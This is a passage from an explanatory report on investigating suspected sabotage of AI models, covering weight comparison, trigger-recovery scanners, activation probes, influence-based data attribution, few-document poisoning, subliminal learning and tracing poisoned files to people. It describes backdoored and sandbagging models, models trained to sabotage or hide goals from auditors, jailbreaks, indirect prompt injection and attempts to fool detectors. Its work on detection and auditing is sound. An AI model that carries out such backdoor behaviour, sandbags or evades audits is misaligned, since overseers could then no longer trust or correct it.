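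Published explanations are also far from a random sample of cases. Developers usually publish one after many users have noticed the problem, and few people notice a well-made backdoor. Accidental faults are probably easier to explain, because nobody has removed the evidence. A company that found sabotage might keep quiet to protect a criminal investigation or its reputation. These biases would all make deliberate attacks look rarer than they are.

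Another bias has the opposite effect. Developers fix many small faults without writing about them, and nearly all of those are presumably innocent, so the innocent share of all anomalies is probably higher than four in five. The share may be much lower among anomalies that harm one particular customer or political group, and investigators most need a figure for those.

The accounts also come from the organisations under suspicion. xAI had an interest in blaming an unauthorised edit instead of its management, and Anthropic had an interest in denying that it had lowered its models' quality to save money. Outsiders can check small parts of these accounts. For example, OpenAI published a command that lets anyone run its coding tool without the instruction that suppresses mentions of goblins. But outsiders can't inspect the reward records, server logs or prompt histories that the companies used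 to determine the causes.

For an anomaly like R1's, an investigator could reasonably assign sabotage a prior probability anywhere from 1% to 20% and check whether the conclusion holds across that range. These figures are guesses, but 1% would suit a fault that affects everyone, and 20% would suit one that hurts only the developer's opponents.

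## What can the weights reveal?

An investigator who has a model's weights can compare them with those of a trusted copy, search for text that the model has memorised from its training data, and try to reconstruct the trigger of a hidden behaviour. They can also record the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. All of these methods require the weights, so outsiders can use them only on models whose weights are published, such as DeepSeek-R1.

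### Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

A model file stores the weights in large tables. To compare two copies, an analyst subtracts each number in the trusted copy from the matching number in the suspect one and looks for rows that changed much more than the others. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) flags any row whose change is more than three standard deviations above the average.

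Subtracting the original model's weights from those of a suspect copy can reveal a change that hardly affects ordinary behaviour. One altered copy of Microsoft's Phi-2 differed from the original in roughly 5,600 of its 2.8 billion weights, or about 0.0002%. On each of eight ordinary test prompts, the two models ranked the same next token first. But the change in the most heavily altered row of weights was 226 standard deviations above the average.

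Comparing a model's weights with the original can also flag harmless changes. Tanveer compared three altered copies of a Llama model with the original. One had a direct edit to its weights, one had learned a backdoor from poisoned data, and one had received only harmless extra training. The comparison flagged all three, with top scores of 20.4, 14.6 and 14.1 respectively. The direct edit affected three tables, while the poisoned and the harmless training each affected 196. The comparison gave a clue about how the model was changed, but it couldn't separate the poisoned copy from the harmless one.

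The trusted copy also has to be closely related to the suspect model. For DeepSeek-R1, the natural choice is its published base model, but subtracting its weights from R1's would mix any tampering with everything else R1 learned in later training. A developer that saves a checkpoint every few hours can compare versions separated by only a few hours of training.

Even when investigators can compare a model with a close relative, it can be hard to work out what a difference between them does. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors pairs of models, one clean and one altered. In one round, the altered language model promoted the detergent brand Tide. Comparing the models' internals didn't expose this, but chatting with them about relevant subjects did. In another round, the altered model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. Despite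 having a strong hint, the auditors found only two related neurons by comparing the models' internals.

Analysts without a trusted copy can look for unusual statistical patterns in the weights. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, studied this approach in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the approach as fast and needing little computation. It worked best on small models, when analysts had a set of reference models. On large, complex models, the signs of tampering became too faint to distinguish from normal variation.

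### Recovering memorised text and triggers

TrojAI's most successful method overall was trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to an input that sets off its hidden behaviour. This is difficult with language models because they have so many possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can receive more than 10²² different five-token strings. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

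Microsoft researchers found a way to shorten the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. With nothing to answer, the model often recites training examples.
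2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that recur in them.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs from its normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten fragments that score best.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

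In tests on models of up to 14 billion weights, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase when given the trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code when given one. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Most of its failures occurred because it lost the true trigger during the second or third step.

These results are good, but the test was fairly narrow. The researchers had poisoned 45 of the 47 models themselves, using two behaviours from earlier research at Anthropic. They say the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but this is true only of its first three steps. The fourth step used one score for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. To find a hidden political bias, for example, investigators would have to write a new score, so they would need some idea of what they were looking for.

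The scanner also depends on memorisation, which varies between models. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. Tanveer ran a smaller version of the search on two of the altered Llama copies. The poisoned copy produced the attacker's target phrase in 31 of 39 outputs, but never the trigger. The directly edited copy produced neither the phrase nor the trigger. This would be expected if the edit left no training examples to reproduce, so a failed search doesn't rule out a direct edit.

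A recovered trigger may also differ from the one the attacker chose. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words also produced harmful answers in several kinds of backdoor. So if a scanner recovered a Russian word, investigators couldn't conclude that the attacker spoke Russian.

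### Reading activations

A linear probe is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score. Researchers fit it to examples of two kinds, such as honest and deceptive answers, then apply it to new prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a probe would rank a randomly chosen triggered case above a randomly chosen ordinary case more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes worked even though their examples were unrelated to the trigger.

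But a probe reacts only when the trigger is present, so investigators need a prompt that contains it. The payments firm's saved prompts would be ideal. According to the paper, a probe may also fail on a different family of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade it.

Haselhorst and colleagues do not need a triggering prompt. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. They then run both models on 5,180 other prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

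One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above normal, while prompts that nearly matched it scored about four above. The ranking scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 means all the relevant prompts came first, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with a fixed-string trigger, the score was only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The test may be somewhat easy, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

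The method also reportedly detects political censorship and models that learned to cheat on coding tests. This range makes it more useful for finding unusual behaviour but less useful for proving sabotage, since a developer's policy and an attacker's backdoor can both produce a large difference.

An activation pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler patterns, to study models that switched from English to French or German on a trigger. Some patterns were almost perfect indicators of triggered prompts but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other patterns did suppress it. To establish a cause, investigators therefore have to change something and see whether the behaviour stops, as the developer in the invented case did by retraining without the 300 examples.

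### How much does a positive result prove?

Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without a trusted copy. It tries rare tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual activations, and checks the output for suspicious requests, such as one to run a program. It then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". In a test on 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious".

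On these figures, a "suspicious" label reduces the odds that a model has a backdoor to a fifth of what they were, because every clean model received the label but only one in five backdoored models did.

The "backdoored" label looks much better, because none of the 17 clean models received it. But a scanner that wrongly gave 16% of clean models that label would still make no such mistake in a sample of 17 about 5% of the time (0.84¹⁷ ≈ 0.05). The true false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as about 16%, at the 95% confidence level. The scanner caught 80% of the backdoored models, so the likelihood ratio of a "backdoored" verdict could be as low as 80 ÷ 16, or 5. The table shows how that verdict would change different starting suspicions if the false-alarm rate were 16% and if it were 1%.

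| Probability of a backdoor before the scan | After the verdict, with 16% false alarms | After the verdict, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 1% | 5% | 45% |
| 20% | 56% | 95% |

For a model picked at random from a public site, 0.1% might be a reasonable initial probability of a backdoor, and a positive verdict would still leave that probability below 1%. A scanner that catches 80% of backdoors would have to be tested on about 3,700 clean models without a false alarm to show that a positive verdict could raise the probability from 0.1% to 50%. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 21%, which would make its likelihood ratio only about 4.

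Even these figures may overstate how well Tanveer's scanner works, because Tanveer adjusted its rules after seeing how they performed on some of the same models. The 80% detection rate is also based on only five models.

The calculation uses only the scanner's verdict, but a good scanner provides more than that. In one altered Llama model, Tanveer's scanner found six tokens that made the model output a request to open the computer's calculator. An investigator can enter those tokens to confirm the behavior, then try them on other copies of the same model. If only the suspect copy responds this way, that is far stronger evidence of a change than the verdict alone.

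### What auditors found with and without access

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and another team tries to discover it. In 2025, Anthropic had teams of human researchers play this game with a model that had learned to keep a goal secret. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports how AI agents did at the same game. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals found the goal in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and combining the findings of many raised the rate to 42%. The data search and the tools for reading internals were both key to finding the goal. Anthropic had developed the agents on this game, so they might do worse on a new one.

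Access to internals helped much less in a larger set of games. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI auditor on 56 models built with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to a country. The auditor had ten guesses for each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting alone. It did best, at 58%, with a tool that used a second model to write many varied texts for the audited model to complete. This tool needs no access to the audited model's internals.

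Tools for reading internals did help with some models. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on suspect models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. But one tool, which pushed the suspect's activations towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3%. The auditor sometimes had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. It also had no tool for searching the training data, which may partly explain why it benefited less from access than the agents in Anthropic's game.

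Human auditors did badly when their opponents set out to mislead them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team examined five models, two of which underperformed on tests unless the prompt contained a password. After 160 person-hours studying transcripts, prompts and probes, the team classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three of the others as underperforming. The models' makers had given them harmless quirks, such as a fondness for double negatives, which triggered the probes. The team then got another 80 hours and the option to retrain the models, and classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer always restored the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too.

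The results were much better when the saboteurs had no training in concealment. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a human auditor used its reports and transcripts to identify all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it.

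This auditor succeeded from behaviour alone, while Taylor and colleagues' team failed even though it could use probes. The games differed in other ways too, but the disguise probably affected the results more than access to the model's internals did.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Better tools may not solve the problem. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that someone who controls the training of certain simple networks can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, an assumption that modern encryption also relies on. It also assumes that the attacker secretly chooses the random numbers used in training.

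*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines attackers with less control, who can only supply poisoned examples. These attackers have to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. If the developer's training run can learn that rule from the examples, a defender can learn it by running the same training on an equal number of examples. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model, so the backdoor wouldn't work. For example, suppose the backdoor fails on at most 2% of triggers and activates by mistake on at most 1% of ordinary inputs. If the defender's training run is equally successful, the defender's version of the rule will be wrong on at most 2% of inputs overall.

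Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. The attack and the reconstruction became more successful together when the trigger rule was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when the rule was as hard as a cryptographic problem.

This result offers limited reassurance because the defender needs inputs already marked as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule from such examples, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a backdoor. It would help a developer whose customers have logged hundreds of incidents, but not one with only a vague suspicion. It also doesn't cover attackers who can write to the weights directly. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who hid a backdoor this way, and Christiano and colleagues (2025), who found that some backdoors defeat every defence if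 the attacker can choose exactly what the model computes.

### From a change in the weights to a person

These methods are most useful for establishing the cause of an anomaly. Suppose a developer has 64 checkpoints from a training run and a prompt that sets off the bad behaviour. It can test a checkpoint from the middle, discard the half of the run where the behaviour did not begin, and repeat. After about six tests, it will have found the two checkpoints between which the behaviour appeared. Comparing them may show whether the change is confined to a few tables of weights, which would suggest a direct edit, or spread across the whole model, which would suggest training. If the behaviour developed gradually, the search will show only roughly when it began.

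Even an exact date shows only when the model changed, which may be long after the attacker acted. An outsider could put poisoned text on a website two years before a developer collects it. The employee who started the training run on the day the backdoor appeared may have had nothing to do with the attack.

Intent is harder to establish, because accidents can leave similar traces. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans, which are accidental triggers learned from misleading patterns in the data. For example, if nearly all the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may use the grass to recognise a cow. Deliberate triggers can also be innocent. Microsoft mentions that people insert them as fingerprints, which let a developer recognise copies of its model. A trigger's effect is usually better evidence of intent than its existence. It is hard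 to think of an innocent reason for a model to open programs in response to a meaningless token, but a model can easily learn to write insecure queries by accident.

The weights seldom identify the person responsible, because the same training examples change them in the same way whoever supplied the examples. Memorised text is a partial exception, since a model may repeat an attacker's own words, including any unusual phrase or spelling mistake. Otherwise, an investigator can usually learn at most what access the attacker needed. Evidence that someone edited the weights directly would point away from people who could only plant text on the web. Every engineer who could write to the weights file would remain a suspect, as would anyone who had stolen one of their passwords.

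## Can a behaviour be traced to training data, and the data to a person?

Since the weights rarely point to a person, an investigator usually has to find the training examples that taught the model the behaviour, and then find out who supplied them. Researchers have several methods for finding the examples, with uneven results. The methods used to investigate intrusions become useful again for finding the supplier, because a training example is an ordinary file that somebody wrote, uploaded or sold.

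### Estimating which examples mattered

The surest way to learn whether an example caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without it. Nobody can do that separately for millions of examples, so researchers estimate the result instead. The best-known estimates are influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. They rely on gradients. The gradient for a piece of text describes the small changes to the weights that would make the model better at predicting that text. If a training example and a suspicious output call for similar changes, training on the example probably made the output more likely. The estimate multiplies three things:

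influence = gradient for the output × inverse curvature × gradient for the example

The curvature term corrects for the fact that the model's error is much more sensitive to some changes in the weights than to others. It is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so every practical method either approximates it or, like the simplest ones, leaves it out.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes weaknesses in the formula before testing it. The formula assumes that training continued until no small change to the model would reduce its error, but developers rarely train that long. It also considers one example at a time. In the invented case of the payments firm, removing one of the 300 planted examples would change almost nothing, because the other 299 teach the same behaviour. Each example could therefore get a score near zero even if the estimate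 were exact.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair learned from all the data, and the other from the same data without the sentences that contained a particular fact or point of grammar. This let them confirm that the first model had learned it from those sentences, and then check whether three influence methods identified them. On average, the examples with high influence scores were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or the grammar itself.

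Poisoned data may be especially hard to trace. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so that they knew exactly which documents were responsible. When one document taught each fact, an influence method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When 50 documents taught each fact, it found less than 10%. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test question reduced its success to almost nothing. An attacker who plants hundreds of similar examples therefore makes them harder to trace, even unintentionally, and could easily add irrelevant lookalikes to hide them further.

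Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to one factor in the standard score, which multiplies each token's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token that the model has learned to predict with 99% certainty keeps only a hundredth of its contribution, even though it may carry the fact. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. But plain keyword search also did well throughout, because the invented names appeared in both the question and the right documents. The payments firm's developer could likewise have found the 300 examples by searching for the name of the firm's library.

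Keyword search is less useful when the behaviour has no distinctive name, as with a general tendency to write unsafe code. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) replace the single suspicious output with a direction in the model's activations that represents the behaviour as a whole. They report results comparable to ordinary influence functions with much less computation. With any method, a high score is only a lead; *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates poorly matched what happened when researchers changed the data.

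### Searching for files that resemble the fault

Shan and colleagues introduced "poison forensics" in 2022. Their method groups training files by their estimated influence on the model, discards groups with no connection to the bad behaviour, and repeats until only the responsible files remain. In effect, it tests whether the model would still misbehave without a given group, which is a sensible way to handle the problem of the other 299 examples.

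The method did badly on code, however. *Beware What You Autocomplete* reports that it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files, because the attackers had disguised them as normal code and they didn't form a separate group. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, CodeTracer, published in July 2026. They also say that influence methods don't suit the task because model developers don't store gradients. That claim is too strong, because a model developer that still has the weights and the data can recompute the gradients, though this takes a lot of computation.

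CodeTracer starts from a user's report of a bad output and works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the user's prompt and the bad code and writes a "fingerprint". This is a structured description of the flaw, with a simplified version of the code and a list of ways to disguise it.
2. A second program splits every training file into functions and compares each with the bad code. It keeps the 500 files that contain the closest matches.
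3. The language model reads each of the 500 files and decides whether it has the same unsafe behaviour as the fingerprint.

In one test, a poisoned model built web pages in a way that could let an outsider run code on the server. To hide this, the poisoned files loaded the page-building library under another name, so a search for the usual command would miss them. The fingerprint includes this renaming.

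The researchers mixed 80,000 clean Python files with 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for an attack that writes seven versions of each file. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in tests of eight attacks and three kinds of flaw. Removing the files it flagged cut the attacks' success rates from between 17% and 89% to at most 3%. CodeTracer still worked when attackers padded their code with irrelevant material or added comments telling the language model to ignore the code. Each report cost about 33 cents to investigate.

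CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. The paper rounds this rate to 0.00, but the errors matter when few files are poisoned. In the tests with 20 poisoned files, only 22% to 44% of the flagged files were poisoned, compared with 72% to 83% in the tests with 140. A developer who only wants to repair a model can safely delete 72 clean files, but an investigator who suspected everyone who wrote a flagged file would mostly be suspecting innocent people when few files are poisoned.

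CodeTracer also assumes that the developer has kept its fine-tuning data, that the original model was clean, and that users report faults honestly. Its most important assumption is that the fault is a backdoor. If the payments firm's developer had used CodeTracer, it would probably have listed the 300 examples whether an attacker had planted them or a contractor had collected them by accident. Some of the files it wrongly flagged may contain similar mistakes by honest programmers.

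### How few documents are enough?

An attack can need very few poisoned documents, which makes them harder to find. In the experiment that Banerjee and Aarne used in estimating what an attacker would need, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of four sizes from scratch (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

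If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training data would contain about 260 million of them. An investigator who checked a million at random would find one poisoned document on average, and would have a 38% chance of finding none. A search that flagged clean documents at CodeTracer's rate would list between 80,000 and 230,000 of them alongside the 250 poisoned ones. CodeTracer avoids this by examining only 500 candidates for each report. It missed at most 2% of the poisoned files when they were mixed with 8 million clean ones, but nobody has tried it on a full pre-training dataset.

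Investigators who know the trigger phrase could find every document that contains it with a simple text search. The small number of documents is mainly a problem when investigators have only a vague suspicion, or when the trigger is a situation rather than a phrase.

The result is also limited evidence about real attacks. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether subtler behaviours need more poisoned examples. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. But when they fine-tuned finished models, the absolute number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

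A small number of documents also makes the person harder to find. One person could write 250 documents in a few days from a single account, and would have few chances to make a revealing mistake.

### When the data show no sign of the behaviour

Keyword search and CodeTracer both depend on a visible connection between the training data and the fault. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that there may not be one. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the lists. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often than before. The researchers called this subliminal learning. It occurred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the researchers trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4.1.

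Backdoors also spread this way to some extent, so an attacker could exploit it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students that learned only from a teacher's number lists answered in French 23.5% of the time when they saw such a name, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and never when they saw a man's name or no name. These students received the teacher's probabilities for each next token as well as the numbers it chose. Students given only the numbers needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and their rate at the end of training was 8.5%.

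Models can also pick up a trait from ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a preference for one animal to paraphrase unrelated sentences, then removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training student models on the remaining paraphrases raised their preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. Students still picked up the preference when the sentences contradicted it.

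Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in 13% with no system prompt. An auditor who changed the system prompt could easily miss a trait that customers would see.

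Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report a variant that crosses between model families and survives attempts to filter the data. In their experiments, success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples, which is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. That would help an investigator, since few people can supply a large share of a developer's dataset.

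Influence methods score an example by its effect on the weights, regardless of what it says, which could make them useful here. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested them on three models with three animals each. They ranked the number lists by influence, then trained new students on the top tenth and the bottom tenth. The ranking worked well for one model's preference for dogs. But for three of the nine combinations of model and animal, even the best method ranked whole lists no better than chance. That method was more consistent when scoring single tokens. The researchers couldn't explain why it worked in some cases and failed in others, so an investigator who found nothing this way could not conclude that the data were clean.

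If no single example appears to have caused the behaviour, investigators can still test whole sources. Suppose a developer fine-tuned its model on data from 32 suppliers, and only one is responsible. The developer can halve the list repeatedly, as with checkpoints, retraining without one half each time to see whether the behaviour remains. Five retrainings would identify the supplier, even if nobody understood how its data caused the behaviour. This is only practical for fine-tuning, since repeating a large pre-training run even once is extremely expensive. It also requires a record of which supplier provided each example.

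### From a file to a person

Once investigators have a file, they can ask who put it where the developer would collect it. The evidence depends on how the file arrived. Souly and colleagues mention two routes: edits to the public web and outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data. The table adds others that earlier cases suggest.

| How the file arrived | Records that may lead to a person | Why they may mislead |
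|---|---|---|
| Public code repository | Account name, email address, times of changes, the account's other projects | Contributors can set the names and times on their own computers |
| Existing website | Edit history, archived copies, the editor's IP address | The text may be a copy, or someone may have hacked the site |
| Expired domain that the attacker bought | Date of purchase, the registrar's customer record, payment | The buyer may have used a false name or a stolen card |
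| Contractor or data supplier | Contracts, invoices, delivery logs, the account of each worker | The worker may have copied the material without reading it |
| Developer's own systems | Logins, change history, building access | The attacker may have used a colleague's password |

Investigators can pivot from one identifier to another, much as they do in an intrusion. An email address attached to a poisoned file may also appear on a domain registration, and the registrar may hold a payment record with a real name. Even an attacker who buys a cheap expired domain has to pay for it somehow. Private investigators will often get no further, because registrars and payment companies are unlikely to share customer records without a court order.

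Investigators can easily rule out some suspects by checking dates. If a developer copied a repository on 1 March, nothing contributors added on 2 March can have affected the model. Investigators should take these dates from the hosting company's log, not from the times that contributors attach to their changes.

Copying is a bigger problem, because people constantly repost code and articles, and developers commonly remove duplicates before training. The remaining copy may have been posted by someone who merely liked the text, and the dataset may no longer include the web address where the author first published it. Investigators then have to search archives for the earliest version, and they can never be sure they have found it.

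### Pliny the Liberator and DeepSeek-R1

The best-known claim that someone poisoned a commercial model through public text is unusual because it came from the person responsible. Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a researcher who publishes "jailbreaks", prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, February 2025) claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's public repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. As evidence, it described a short prompt that named Pliny's online account and told R1 to free itself as Pliny had freed other models. It reported that R1, with no internet connection, then stopped following its safety rules.

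The evidence for this case is weaker than Banerjee and Aarne suggest when they write that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1. Figueroa and Pliny present no record of what DeepSeek trained on. They infer it from the prompt's success, the account name in the prompt and the repository being public. They also had reasons to favour a dramatic explanation, because the story adds to Pliny's reputation and the site that published it, 0DIN, sells AI security products.

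At least two other explanations fit. R1 may have learned who Pliny was from news reports and social media, and followed a request to act like one of Pliny's freed models. Or its safety training may have been so weak that many similar prompts would have worked, whatever name they used.

A similar incident from the same period shows how easily people can confuse poisoned training data with text a model retrieves through search. Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics and said that the method used text "seeded into the internet months ago". The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that some observers called this poisoned training data, but Pliny said the model had found the text through its search tool. A security researcher quoted in the article classified it as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions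 in a document it has just fetched. This needs no tampering with the model's training. Figueroa and Pliny rule out retrieval through search for R1 by saying that it had no live connection, which anyone can check by running the published weights offline.

Outsiders could test the remaining explanations too. They could replace Pliny's name in the prompt with an invented one. If R1 still dropped its rules just as often, the repository probably wouldn't be the cause. They could also give R1 or its published base model the start of a distinctive passage from the repository and check whether it continues the passage word for word. If it did, that would be good evidence that the passage, or a copy of it, was in the training data. The decisive test would be to retrain the model without the repository, which only DeepSeek could do.

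If Pliny had said nothing and the prompt had contained a meaningless phrase instead of a name, someone who stumbled on the phrase could have found the repository by searching public code. They could then have checked the account's history to see when the phrase first appeared and what else the owner had published. Pliny's real name might have remained unknown, like that of the Jia Tan account's owner in the XZ Utils affair. Without DeepSeek's records, investigators could have said that the account published the phrase and that R1 responded to it, but not that publishing the phrase caused the response.

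Intent would have been even harder to establish. A public collection of jailbreaks is useful to people who want to try them, so its author may not have thought about training data. Even the announcement leaves intent unclear for R1, because Figueroa and Pliny credit the idea of planting prompts in public datasets to Dominick Romano, who discussed it with other AI enthusiasts in July 2024. Here the name is known but the cause is unproven, whereas the developer in the payments firm's case knew the cause but had no name.

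### What a developer has to record

Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from, together with logs that nobody can secretly alter. To trace an anomaly all the way to a person, a developer would need at least the following:

- **A manifest for every dataset.** This lists each file with its web address or supplier, the date of collection, and the employee or automatic process that added it.
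- **A hash of each file**, both on arrival and after cleaning. The two hashes help to show whether someone changed a file inside the company.
- **A log of filtering and duplicates**, including the addresses of copies that the developer removed, since one of them may be the original.
- **The order of training**, meaning which examples the model saw between one checkpoint and the next.
- **The origin of any model-generated data**: which model wrote it, under what system prompt, and who ran it. Subliminal learning makes this record essential, because the text itself may reveal nothing.

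A developer who knows the order in which a model saw its training data can combine a search of the data with a search of the checkpoints. If a run has 64 evenly spaced checkpoints and the behaviour appears between two of them, the examples in that interval are a sixty-fourth of the total. But Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor begins to work after the model has seen a certain number of poisoned documents, so many of those documents may come before that interval. Investigators should use the interval to find a few poisoned examples, and then search the whole dataset for others like them.

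These records cost little to keep compared with the cost of training. At 200 bytes per document, a manifest for 260 million documents would take up about 52 gigabytes. Keeping the text itself is harder, because copyright or privacy law may give a developer reasons to delete it. Even after the text is deleted, investigators who find an old copy of a suspect page in a web archive can compute its hash, and a match with the manifest would show that the developer had collected exactly that text.

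## When do similarities between models show a common origin?

Analysts link two computer intrusions when both used a server that few other people could have used. Likewise, an investigator who finds the same anomaly in two AI models will want to know their lineage, meaning the earlier models, or outputs of earlier models, used to build them. Lineage matters for safety because, as *Stemma* (2026) points out, a model's biases and vulnerabilities can spread to the models that other developers derive from it. Public records are of limited help in tracing lineage. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million models, lets uploaders leave the parent model blank, and has no documented parent for over 60% of them.

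### Grading what two models share

The table grades six kinds of overlap by how easily each can arise without common ancestry. The grades are judgements, not measurements.

| What the two models share | How it can arise without common ancestry | Strength as evidence of ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical weights | Practically impossible | Very strong |
| The same rare errors or obscure knowledge | Both learned from the same unusual data, or one learned from the other's outputs | Strong evidence of a common source, which may be data |
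| Similar statistics, such as how widely the weights vary in each layer | Similar designs and training methods | Moderate, if unrelated models seldom match so closely |
| The same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens | Developers reuse published tokenizers | Weak |
| Similar style | Both learned from much the same web text | Weak |
| One model gives the other's name as its own | The web is full of chatbot transcripts | Very weak |

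Matching weights are distinctive because training starts from random numbers. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, trained four small models using two random starts and two datasets. Models with the same start had matching weights even when they learned from different data, but those with different starts showed no significant match even when they learned from the same data.

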